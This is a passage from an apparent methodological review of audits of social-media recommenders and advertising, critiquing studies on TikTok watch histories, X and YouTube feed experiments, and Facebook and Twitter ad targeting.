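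The files recorded when each video started but not how long the person watched it, so the researchers used the gap before the next video. If a 30-second video starts at 20:00:00 and the next starts at 20:00:12, the person watched 12 seconds of the first, or 40%. The researchers treated gaps of more than 105 seconds as breaks and left them out. This was sensible when nearly all videos were short, but it would also exclude a three-minute video that someone watched to the end. TikTok has allowed videos of up to 10 minutes since 2022, so a new audit should base the limit on each video's length.

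Participants watched 45% of videos to the end. Only 10.3% of views were of videos from accounts they already followed, and that share stayed around 10% even as people followed more accounts. Zannettou and colleagues suggest that TikTok may deliberately limit videos from followed accounts. Another possibility is that many of those accounts rarely posted.

The average number of videos watched per day roughly doubled within 80 days. Everyone in the study was still an active TikTok user when they donated their data, so the sample left out people who had lost interest and quit the app. Including them would have made the trend less steep, so the increase does not show that TikTok makes people watch more.

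The researchers could retrieve details for only 83% of the distinct videos, because the rest were deleted or private. *Counting How the Seconds Count* covered about 70% of each person's history. These gaps are a serious problem for an audit of harmful content, because platforms delete videos that break their rules. Suppose auditors can classify 700 of 1,000 views and find that 14 of them, or 2%, are harmful. If 10% of the missing 300 were also harmful, the true figure would be 4.4%. Auditors should report such a range alongside the simple percentage.

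Minimum requirements for contributed data also affect the averages. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* accepted only histories with at least 90 days of viewing. Its 4.2 million views therefore come from regular users and probably exclude anyone who opens TikTok once a week.

### Estimating how much of a feed is personalised

Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, used the same donations to estimate how often TikTok bases a recommendation on a person's interests. They took the first 1,000 videos from each of 220 people and labelled a video "exploit" if it matched the person's earlier behaviour and "explore" if it didn't. A video matched if, for example, it shared a hashtag or creator with one of the previous 50 videos that the person had liked or watched to the end.

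To estimate how many matches happened by chance, the researchers shuffled the videos between users, swapping one person's 300th video with someone else's 300th, and applied the same rules. About 20% of the shuffled videos still matched, compared with just over 50% in the real feeds. They concluded that TikTok was using people's interests in 30% to 50% of recommendations.

The lower figure comes from subtracting 20 from 50. A more careful correction assumes that a share *p* of videos is personalised and that 20% of the others match by chance:

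p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.5

This gives *p* = 0.375, or about 38%.

Even this may be too high, because shuffling also mixes up countries, languages and dates. Two videos in a Nigerian user's feed may share a hashtag only because both are popular in Nigeria that week. If shuffling replaced one of them with a Brazilian video from a year earlier, the match would disappear, and its loss would look like evidence of personal interests. Swapping videos only between people in the same country and the same week would be a fairer baseline, though it would need more contributors.

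Vombatkere and colleagues also concluded that likes and follows were the main drivers of personalisation. People with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of their videos, against 3% for those with the least. But the labels depend on likes. Someone who likes many videos will have more liked hashtags for later videos to match, even if TikTok ignores likes. The comparison therefore can't establish how much weight TikTok gives likes.

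In these feeds, the share of personalised videos levelled off after about 100 videos. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found a different pattern with automated accounts in 2025. TikTok showed accounts that liked videos at random a wide range of content at first, then concentrated on their apparent interests after around 1,000 videos. TikTok may have changed in the meantime, or it may treat automated accounts differently. Either way, auditors should not assume that the first 1,000 videos represent what comes later.

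### Newer donation studies of TikTok

The largest recent project came from the Washington Post, which collected watch histories from 1,100 TikTok users. The histories covered six months of 2024 and about 15 million videos, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Spending hours on TikTok?*. The exported data still lacked viewing times and did not record when someone had pressed "Not Interested", as iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025) reports. Auditors therefore have to infer whether users liked or disliked most of the videos they saw.

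YPulse's *Once TikTok's algorithm learns users' vibe* (2025) reports results that largely agree with those from the earlier donations. About 90% of videos came from creators the viewer did not follow, almost exactly the share Zannettou and colleagues found. Average daily watch time again roughly doubled, this time over six months. The 90% figure is more convincing because the two projects recruited very different people and still agreed. I am less convinced by the rise in watch time, since both projects could have missed people who had stopped using TikTok.

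In Germany, 681 people donated their TikTok histories to news organisations and researchers examining political content. According to the Stuttgarter Zeitung, around 80% of those surveyed voted for the Greens or the Left Party. The data are useful for studying which left-wing videos these voters see, but a high overall share of left-wing videos would reflect the donors' politics more than TikTok's.

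The Post also tracked particular topics in people's feeds, which the earlier studies had not done. Its analysis of nearly 900 American users found that mental health videos were "stickier" than many other kinds (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Watching one brought more of them into the feed, and they were harder to get rid of afterwards.

*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026) used simulated accounts and found that 22.5% of the videos shown to accounts that engaged with mental health content were potentially harmful, roughly twice the rate for accounts that avoided it. But for every kind of account, at least 98.5% of sessions included a potentially harmful video within about the first 40. If the researchers had reported only whether an account saw any such video, avoiding the topic would have appeared to make almost no difference.

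## Separating the recommender's effect from the user's choices

If watching one mental health video brings more of them into the feed, as the Washington Post found on TikTok, a record of the feed can't show how much of it the viewer asked for. The same goes for politics. Someone who sees many partisan posts may have sought them out, and the recommender learns from what people seek. The causes form a loop:

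interests → clicks and follows → feed → more clicks and follows → next feed

Interests also affect people's opinions directly. A committed Democrat will probably see more partisan posts and dislike Republicans more than other people do, even if the feed has no influence on anyone's opinions.

Suppose a platform shows Ana and Ben 100 posts each per day. It sets the political share of each feed halfway between 10% and the political share of that person's clicks the day before. Half of Ana's clicks were on political posts, so she gets 30 political posts. 10% of Ben's were, so he gets 10. The platform applies the same rule to both, and their feeds differ only because of their past clicks.

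Whether the algorithm increased Ana's exposure to political posts depends on what she would have seen otherwise. Her record shows 30 political posts. If the latest posts from the accounts she follows would have included 20, the ranking added 10, but if they would have included 40, it removed 10. Auditors can't tell which from her record, so they have to find the counterfactual somewhere else.

### Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one

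One solution is to collect two feeds for each person, the platform's ranked feed and a list of the newest posts from the accounts they follow. Both reflect the same follows at the same moment, so differences between people can't explain how the two feeds differ.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They took the first 10 tweets from each feed, shuffled them and asked participants about every one. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the answers vary.

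| What participants reported | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Their own feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

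The last row shows that participants wanted the algorithm's selection of political tweets less than the political tweets in the chronological feed. So the algorithm was not simply giving them what they wanted, as it would have been if they followed accounts mainly for angry tweets.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the 10 tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less hostile than Twitter's feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Because each person's feed was drawn from only about 20 tweets, the researchers couldn't test whether people would welcome civil posts from their opponents.

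For Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, the baseline was everything that the followed accounts had posted over several weeks, as far as the researchers could collect it. They used a browser extension to record what Twitter showed 463 French volunteers, and calculated:

amplification = (share of a group's tweets shown ÷ share of all followed accounts' tweets shown) − 1

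Suppose the accounts someone follows post 10,000 tweets, and Twitter shows the person 500 of them (5%). If 220 of the 10,000 are toxic and Twitter shows 16 of those (7.3%), toxic tweets are about 45% more likely to be shown than tweets overall. The real figure was 49%. Only 2.2% of the tweets were toxic to begin with, so this amounts to roughly one extra toxic tweet in every hundred shown.

Neither baseline is neutral. A chronological feed favors accounts that post constantly, and in the French data the most active 10% of followed accounts wrote more than half the tweets. Twitter showed fewer tweets from accounts averaging over 10 a day than would be expected from their output, and about twice as many as expected from accounts with under 576 followers. A feed that took one post from each followed account in turn would also ignore predicted engagement, but Twitter's ranking would look quite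 different when compared with that baseline.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, made in autumn 2024 with 715 American users of X. The researchers used a language model to identify the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared them with the values participants said they held. Posts from followed accounts tended to match people's own values (an average correlation of 0.30), while the values that X's ranking favoured correlated negatively with them (−0.15). The mismatch was clear for Democrats in both the main study and a replication. For Republicans the correlation was close to zero in both, slightly negative in the main study and slightly positive in the replication.

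Epstein and colleagues suspect that Democrats reply to posts they object to and that X treats the replies as a sign of interest. Ana's clicks would then be a poor guide to what she values. The evidence for this is thin, since replies made up 6.8% of the engagement they recorded, which would be only about 65 of the 961 actions they could analyse. They also cite a 2023 document in which a reply counted up to 27 times as much as a like, but Bekavac and Mayer could not find the working weights in X's 2025 code.

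All three studies estimate how ranking changes what people see, given the accounts they already follow. But people often follow an account because the algorithm showed it to them, so the chronological feed partly reflects the algorithm's past influence.

### Randomising a button or a whole feed

Random assignment is another way to account for users' interests. With enough contributors, committed partisans and people who avoid politics should be about equally common in every group.

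*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) describes a controlled experiment in which Mozilla tested whether YouTube's feedback buttons work. Mozilla's extension gave 22,722 volunteers a "Stop Recommending" button. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing it sent YouTube a "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history" signal, or, in a control group, no signal (Popular Science, *Clicking 'dislike' on YouTube probably doesn't do much to customize your feed*).

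The control group matters because unwanted videos may become rarer anyway as people watch other things. For example, if similar videos fall from 40 to 20 per 1,000 recommendations in the control group after people press the button, and from 40 to 15 in the "Dislike" group, the signal has prevented a quarter of those that would otherwise have appeared. After analysing about 568 million recommendations, Mozilla called the real effect "meager" and found that most unwanted videos still got through. This is good evidence about how YouTube responds to an explicit request, but it doesn't show how much the recommender as a whole affects what people watch.

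Auditors can also randomise the recommendations and leave the choice to the viewer. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, people picked from four suggestions after each YouTube video. One group got three that shared the last video's political slant and one that opposed it, while the other group got two of each. The difference had limited effects on polarisation, but each person watched at most five videos in a single session.

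*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer experiment that covered X's whole feed. The researchers paid 4,965 active American users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. They didn't need X's cooperation because users can switch between the two feeds themselves. About three-quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

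| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | No significant change |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 SD | No significant change |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | No significant change |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | No significant change | No significant change |

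For example, 41% of users who switched to the algorithmic feed had a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

Turning the algorithm off did not reverse these shifts. A full reversal would have lowered the combined measure of political attitudes by about 0.12 SD. Instead, the measure rose by an estimated 0.02 SD in a group three times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the asymmetry. Gauthier and colleagues think people who try the algorithmic feed start following conservative activists and keep following them after they leave it.

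That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the change in attitudes. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. About 270 people switched, so the gap is about 10 people. The two starting groups may also differ, because anyone using the chronological feed had rejected X's default and may react differently to the algorithm. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but it can't rule out differences in personality.

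The results for turning the algorithm on therefore come from about 1,200 people who had previously avoided it. They show how seven weeks of X's algorithm affected those people, and it may affect new users differently.

European auditors could try the same design on other platforms. Bekavac and Mayer note that the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling. Contributors could agree to use whichever feed the auditor randomly assigns them.

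### Reordering the feed with a browser extension

Switching feeds changes many things at once, including the topics, the accounts and the age of the posts. If attitudes then change, it is hard to know which difference was responsible. A browser extension can instead alter one kind of post and leave the rest unchanged.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on X during the 2024 US election campaign. (*Science* published the study in November 2025 under a new title.) A browser extension intercepted the feed as it loaded and sent it to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile and made up about 11% of what participants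 normally saw.

The 1,256 participants each joined one of two parallel 10-day experiments, with no changes to their feeds for the first three days. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for half the participants, which cut their exposure by 91%. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the person's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

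Ratings rose by 2.1 points compared with the control group when participants saw fewer hostile posts (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and fell by 2.5 points when they saw more (0.2 to 4.8). Each change is only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and both intervals come close to zero, although the effect sounds large when Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of rising hostility between American parties.

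Oddly, removing nearly all the hostile posts had no more effect than adding a modest number. This may be because the added posts differed from the removed ones. An extension can only rearrange posts that X has already sent, so the researchers had to take the extra ones from other participants' feeds, and they chose posts that matched the reader's views. The intervals are also wide enough for the true effects to differ considerably.

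Most participants (74%) noticed no change in their experience on X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement and conclude that any effect would be small, but the reposting figures don't really support that. People who saw extra hostile posts reposted 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but a doubling would matter to a platform, and the study could not rule it out.

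An extension also leaves X's own system in place, so X still chooses the posts and learns from what the participant likes, without retraining its models to avoid hostility. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of seeing different posts for a week. It doesn't capture how people might change what they write if X demoted hostile posts for everyone.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer test on Facebook, X and Reddit. They randomly assigned people to one of five alternative rankings or a control group, and their extension could add posts as well as move them. According to the paper's subtitle, polarisation fell "without sacrificing engagement". Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension between July and September 2024, 45% removed it within a week, and only 5,294 still had it on 10 January. Such losses reduce precision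 and can bias the result if one ranking causes a particular kind of user to leave.

### Replaying real histories with bots

A bot can replay the same viewing history several times and make different choices after each replay, which no contributor can do. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) selected 125 histories from a panel of American desktop users, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right channels.

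For each history, four bots with fresh watch histories first watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about all four. One then continued with the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules: take the top video in the sidebar, pick a sidebar video at random, or pick one from the homepage at random. The researchers scored every video by the political leaning of its channel and calculated:

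user's preference = partisanship of the user's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

The bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real users had. The gap was small for people with centrist histories and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. A separate test with mostly far-left histories gave similar results. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommendations, if anything, have a moderating effect.

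But the experiment's measure of preference also includes choices people made among recommendations. Suppose YouTube's sidebar shows 30 videos, 6 of them far-right. A bot choosing at random watches a far-right video 20% of the time. A person who always clicks on one of the 6 watches only far-right videos. The bot's viewing is far more moderate, yet every far-right video the person watched came from a recommendation. The experiment is strong evidence that YouTube doesn't push passive viewers towards extremes. It doesn't show what heavy partisans would watch if YouTube stopped making recommendations, because none of the bots had to find videos without recommendations.

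A second experiment tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's tastes change. After bots switched from a far-right history to a centrist one, far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos of the switch, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but made little difference in the sidebar.

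To save time, the researchers had the bots watch each video for half as long as the real person had, and compressed months of viewing into two or three days. They also replayed histories from 2021 and 2022 on YouTube as it was in early 2023. They doubt that the faster viewing affected the results, but could not rule it out.

Other bot studies use invented histories. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 accounts, 60 for each of six political groups. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with accounts that had watched either Democratic or Republican content, and found that TikTok treated the two kinds asymmetrically. These designs can show that an algorithm responds differently to different histories, but not whether it gives real partisans more partisan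 content than they would choose themselves.

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree most sharply over whether feeds make people dislike the other party. Piccardi and colleagues found that they can, while Gauthier and colleagues found no effect. Both studies took place on X, though a year apart, so a better explanation for the different results is what the researchers changed. Piccardi's extension removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts and little else. In Gauthier's study, turning on X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts by only about 2.5 percentage points, and it also showed users more entertainment and less news.

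The timing of survey questions also matters. Milli and colleagues asked users how they felt about the other political side right after each tweet, when any reaction would be strongest. In Piccardi's experiment, the extension also put short surveys in the feed, in which the group with fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness. By the day after the experiment, the effect on emotions was no longer significant.

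The studies also conflict partly because of which outcomes they measured. In Gauthier's study, views on Trump and Ukraine shifted but party loyalty didn't, perhaps because people's feelings about parties are more settled than their views on current events. An auditor who measured only polarisation would have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect.

Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on users' political attitudes on X or on Meta's platforms. The Meta result comes from an experiment that academics ran with the company during the 2020 US election, in which they moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), attributes the apparent difference between Meta's platforms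 and X to platform dynamics and business models. But the results agree wherever researchers made the same comparison, and nobody knows what turning the algorithm on would have done to Facebook users who had avoided it.

Studies also seem to disagree about which side X favours, partly because they don't all count the whole feed. In Gauthier's data, the algorithm increased the conservative share of political posts for Democrats and for everyone else, although liberal posts remained about twice as common overall. Bouchaud and colleagues found that Twitter amplified left-wing accounts for left-wing French users, but they measured this only for accounts that people already followed. About 37% of the tweets in these feeds came from other accounts, and far-right tweets were roughly four times as common among them as among tweets from accounts that left-wing participants followed.

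### Effects that take longer than the experiment

Even seven weeks is short compared with the years many people spend on a platform. Gauthier and colleagues found signs of a slow effect in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm. Those feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. The sample was small, but if the result is right, comparing ranked and chronological feeds understates the algorithm's influence.

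Auditors can check for this by recording whom contributors follow before the experiment and at its end. They can also collect both feeds from every contributor at both points, whichever feed that person is using.

The recommender's effect on creators is harder to study. If angry posts get more attention, people may learn to write more of them, and those posts then appear in chronological feeds too. An experiment on a few thousand volunteers can't detect this, because a creator with a million followers won't notice that a few of them see a different feed. Researchers would need a platform to change the ranking for whole communities or countries at a time, so that they could compare what people there post afterwards.

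## Measuring who is shown which advertisements

Auditors of a recommendation feed have to separate the platform's influence from the user's. With advertising, the advertiser also affects what people see by choosing whom to reach.

One person's record can't show whether the advertiser or the platform was responsible for the advertisements that person saw. Suppose a woman of 60 sees three advertisements for high-interest loans in a week. The lender may have aimed them at older people, the platform may have predicted that she would click, or everybody may be seeing them. Checking what a relative sees wouldn't help much, since even two people in the same household may see entirely different advertisements, as Angus, Parker and colleagues point out in *What political ads are Australians seeing online* (2025).

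Pooling users' records lets researchers compare the advertisements that different people see. *Beyond content analysis* (2019) develops the simplest approach, which is to count how many people see each advertisement and on how many sites each person sees it. If one person sees an advertisement on many sites and hardly anyone else sees it, the advertiser is probably targeting that person.

When auditors compare groups, they also have to account for the total number of advertisements each group saw. Suppose a job advertisement appears 30 times in men's records and 10 times in women's. If the men saw 20,000 advertisements altogether and the women 10,000, the rates are 1.5 and 1.0 per thousand. The job advertisement therefore made up a 50% larger share of what men saw, although it appeared three times as often in their records.

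### Targeting and delivery

Even a carefully measured difference in who is shown an advertisement can come from ad targeting, where the advertiser chooses the audience, or from ad delivery, where the platform chooses who in that audience sees it.

Contributors' records can look the same whether the platform or the advertiser caused an imbalance in who saw an advertisement. For example, one employer might advertise a warehouse job to all adults in a city, half of them women, and the platform might show it to 8,000 men and 2,000 women. That imbalance arose in delivery, because the employer excluded nobody. A second employer might select an audience that is 80% male, and the platform might pick evenly from it. Again 8,000 men and 2,000 women would see the job, but this time because of the employer's selection.

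An advertisement can reach more men than women even if the platform doesn't predict that men will be more interested. Advertisers compete in auctions for each space on the screen, and the platform picks the winner based on both the bids and how relevant it expects each advertisement to be. If clothing shops bid heavily to reach women, an employer with a fixed budget will win more of the auctions for men. Men may also have been online more on the day the advertisement ran.

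To separate the causes, auditors need the advertiser's settings, the make-up of the eligible audience and some way to allow for competing bids. Facebook discloses some of the advertiser's settings under "Why am I seeing this ad?". *Exploring the Online Micro-targeting Practices of Small, Medium, and Large Businesses* (2022) checked these explanations by buying advertisements aimed at people who had installed the study's browser extension. The explanations matched the settings chosen for those advertisements. However, explanations were collected for only 45% of the advertisements in the study.

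An advertisement's targeting settings don't always show who was eligible to see it. An advertiser can upload a list of customers' email addresses or phone numbers to target, and outsiders can't tell who is on it.

### Collecting advertisements from volunteers and paid panels

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, released its Political Ad Collector in 2017. Readers volunteered to install the browser extension, which copied the advertisements they saw on Facebook along with the explanations of why they had been targeted. Software then picked out the advertisements that looked political.

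Facebook opened a public archive of political advertisements in 2018, and the collector gave outsiders a way to check it. In January 2019 ProPublica reported that the archive lacked political advertisements from four groups, including the National Rifle Association. Gaps like this can occur when an advertiser doesn't declare an advertisement as political and Facebook doesn't detect that it is. Comparing the archive with volunteers' copies of advertisements can reveal these gaps, but searching the archive alone can't.

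That month Facebook also changed its site so that the collector could no longer read the targeting explanations. The company said it was protecting people's information from unauthorised access by browser plug-ins. In *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann include changes that break auditors' tools among the ways Facebook has resisted outside audits.

NYU's extension, Ad Observer, had more than 6,500 volunteers by October 2020. In 2021, after Facebook suspended the accounts of the project's leaders, they wrote that the company's archive was missing more than 100,000 political advertisements.

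The Markup, another American newsroom, paid a panel of people to take part in its Citizen Browser project, using a desktop application that captured what Facebook and YouTube showed them. In April 2021 The Markup reported that companies had targeted credit card advertisements by age, which Facebook's rules against discrimination prohibited. The application had recorded the advertisers' settings, which provided evidence of targeting. An imbalance in who saw the advertisements would not have been enough to show this.

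*Charting the Rise of Third-Party Social Media Advertising* (Bruns, 2025) reports that the Australian Ad Observatory paid more than 100 people to run its mobile toolkit for its study of the 2025 federal election. About 5% of the advertisements recorded on Facebook were political, compared with 2% on Instagram and almost none on TikTok.

Angus and colleagues put the political share of advertisements below 2% in the last week of the campaign. If that held for all 22,000 advertisements in the final collection, at most 440 were political, or about four per participant. That is enough to show what kinds of message reached voters, but not to compare electorates. The share may have risen at the end, since most of the political advertisements appeared in the final days.

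The researchers found roughly one advertisement from another group for every one from a registered party. Some of these groups, such as Mums for Nuclear, had names that suggested ordinary citizens. Australians for Natural Gas presented itself as a grassroots movement, but the broadcaster ABC found that the group was working with the pollster used by the Coalition, the conservative opposition. The QUT report on the election also describes scam advertisements that impersonated people or organisations.

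Platforms' ad libraries show how much advertisers spent, including on services the toolkit doesn't cover. On Google, for instance, a party called Trumpet of Patriots outspent both Labor and the Coalition. Data from volunteers' phones shows what a particular person saw on Facebook, Instagram or TikTok, whether or not anyone had labelled it as political. The ADM+S Centre's *Australian Internet Observatory central to information integrity on climate change* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an Australian Senate committee recommended that the government explore ways to fund independent monitoring of this kind.

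### Targeting criteria in users' Twitter files

Twitter's data exports contained far more about targeting than Facebook's explanations did. For each advertisement a person had seen in the previous 90 days, the export listed the advertiser, the time and the targeting criteria the person had matched. For *What Twitter Knows* (2020), Wei, Stamos and colleagues recruited people in the US and Britain through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They paid 447 people $0.86 each to request their data and a further $7 to upload the advertising files and answer a survey. They obtained usable data from 231 people, covering 240,651 advertisements.

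These files showed 30 types of targeting. Some were familiar, such as age, which advertisers used for 72% of the advertisements. (The paper gives 99.2% for location, but one of its tables records only 31,984 uses, or at most 13%.) Researchers had given little attention to others, in which advertisers uploaded lists of particular people, targeted visitors to their own websites, or asked Twitter to find users who resembled the followers of a chosen account. The files named 2,338 uploaded lists.

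Twitter's rules prohibited targeting by attributes such as race, religion, health and sex life. Nissan had used a list with "AfricanAmericans" in its name, and another advertiser had lists called "Christian Audience to Exclude" and "LGBT Suppression List". H&M had used the keyword "Gay". Wei and colleagues say such cases could be seen as breaking the rules. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim, because a list's name doesn't show who was on it or how the advertiser chose them. But outsiders wouldn't have known the lists existed without the exports.

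The files came without documentation. One field, "matchedTargetingCriteria", could have listed either only the criteria the user matched or all the criteria the advertiser had specified. Team members compared their own files with what they knew about themselves, and one sent Twitter a GDPR request. Twitter took more than four and a half months to confirm that the field listed only the criteria the user had matched. By then the survey was over, and the researchers had worded it more vaguely than they would have needed to if they had known this.

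Twitter's information about its users was also sometimes unreliable. Advertisers had targeted about 20% of participants as male in some advertisements and as female in others. Auditors who want to compare men and women should therefore ask contributors for their gender rather than take it from the platform's file.

Wei and colleagues showed participants real examples of how advertisers had targeted them. Of those asked about targeting by interests, 69% considered it fair, but fewer than half of those asked about targeting by lists that advertisers upload did. The researchers also tested explanations of why an ad was shown, and 79% of participants found the most detailed one useful, compared with 49% for one modelled on Twitter's. The most detailed explanation also made 77% of participants more concerned about their privacy.

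The study is strong evidence of how advertisers targeted people on Twitter in practice, but it can't measure delivery. The files list targeting criteria only for advertisements that a person saw, so they leave out any that the person was eligible to see but Twitter showed to someone else.

### Unequal exposure to harmful advertisements on Facebook

Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023), in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, came closer to separating the two stages. They adapted NYU's extension and recruited 184 Americans through Prolific and Facebook advertisements, aiming for a mix of ages, races, genders and education levels. Each person took part for three months between November 2021 and September 2022 and could earn up to $60. The analysis covers the 132 people who contributed at least 30 advertisements.

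The extension collected 88,509 different advertisements. People classified a random sample of 32,587 by hand, because deciding whether an offer is deceptive can mean visiting the seller's website and reading its reviews. The researchers surveyed participants every month about advertisements they had seen. Participants disliked about half of the deceptive, clickbait and potentially prohibited advertisements and 44% of those for sensitive products, such as loans, gambling or weight-loss programmes, compared with 29% of ordinary ones. Ali and colleagues call the first four categories "problematic".

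On average, problematic advertisements made up 12% of the advertisements a participant saw. The median was 10%, but some participants had shares more than three times that. Of the 132 participants, 36 accounted for 80% of the times a deceptive advertisement appeared, while 60 accounted for the same share of ordinary advertisements. Chance probably explains part of that difference, since the sample contained only about four deceptive advertisements per participant.

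To look for the platform's influence, Ali and colleagues repeated their analysis on advertisements whose buyers had kept Facebook's default audience of all American adults, about 267 million people. These advertisements made up 21% of the sample. The table shows how each group's share of problematic advertisements differed, in percentage points, after allowing for the other characteristics.

| Group and type of advertisement | All advertisements | Open to all US adults |
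|---|---|---|
| Born before 1980: all problematic | +5.1 | +7.7 |
| Women: all problematic | −6.4 | −5.9 |
| Born before 1980: clickbait | +1.7 | +4.1 |
| Black participants: clickbait | +1.3 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Hispanic participants: deceptive | +0.5 (not significant) | +2.8 |

Older people saw more problematic advertisements even when the advertiser had not targeted by age, which is good evidence that targeting alone doesn't explain their exposure. Targeting did contribute, since advertisers included older people in the target audiences for deceptive, clickbait and financial advertisements more often than for ordinary ones.

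The result for women is harder to interpret. Most of the gap in the first column comes from financial advertisements, of which women saw 4.5 points fewer. That category includes both expensive loans and savings accounts, so men saw more offers that could help them as well as more that could hurt them.

Ali and colleagues conclude that Black participants saw more clickbait only when advertisers targeted them, but the figures don't support this. The estimate falls only from 1.3 to 1.1 points between the two analyses. It loses statistical significance because the second analysis uses far fewer advertisements, which makes the estimate less precise. Ad delivery may well have contributed to the difference in how much clickbait participants saw.

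The result for Hispanic participants is also uncertain, because the panel had only 16 of them. The second analysis tested 36 differences without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two would probably appear significant by chance.

The second column reflects delivery as a whole, including the auction and users' past behaviour, so Ali and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they describe it as purely the effect of Facebook's optimisation. Using the default audience rules out selection by the advertiser, but competing bids can still push an advertisement towards older people if other companies pay more to reach the young. The researchers did not know the advertisers' budgets, nor whether participants had blocked particular advertisers or changed their interests in Facebook's settings.

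### Swapping people's advertisements

Platforms justify collecting so much data partly by arguing that people prefer relevant advertisements, though people might simply like the advertisements they are used to. Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Audits*, tested this possibility by showing people advertisements targeted at someone else.

Researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, oversampling people who were not white, and paired them at random. In the first week, a browser extension recorded each person's advertisements without changing them. In the second, it replaced each person's advertisements with ones collected from their partner. Of the 402 people who started, 244 completed both weeks. In a check of 150 web pages, the extension typically caught about 80% of the advertisements.

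Swapping advertisements between real people is better than inserting random ones, because the replacements are as varied and realistic as the originals and differ mainly in whom they were meant for. Lam and colleagues use "targeting" for everything that led to a person being shown an advertisement, including the advertiser's choices and the platform's, so the experiment doesn't separate the two.

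After each week, participants rated a sample of the advertisements they had just seen on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. They preferred their own advertisements to their partner's, but rated even their own close to neutral. Average interest was 3.89 for their own and 2.74 for their partner's, and ratings of how well the advertisements represented them averaged 4.10 and 2.77. Participants clicked on only 123 of about 315,000 advertisements.

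The drop in interest seemed larger for women, non-binary people and people who were not white. If so, ending targeting could make advertising less relevant to groups that generic campaigns tend to overlook. Some of these groups were small (30 participants were Black), so the difference needs to be tested with more people.

Lam and colleagues also asked participants how interested they were in individual advertisements before and after the swap. Interest in advertisements meant for their partner rose by 16.9%, while interest in their own fell by 1.6%. The researchers conclude that participants had begun to get used to the new advertisements, and that familiarity may explain part of targeting's apparent success.

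The evidence for this second finding is much weaker. Lam and colleagues describe the increase as more than one point on the scale, but 17% of an average rating near 3 is about half a point. They may have averaged each person's percentage change, which can exaggerate a rise, as it apparently did in the Shipt audit.

The experiment also had no group that kept its own advertisements for both weeks, so it is hard to know whether people would have rated their partner's advertisements higher the second time even without the swap. A direct test of familiarity would compare a person's ratings of the partner's advertisements they saw during the swap with their ratings of those they did not see.

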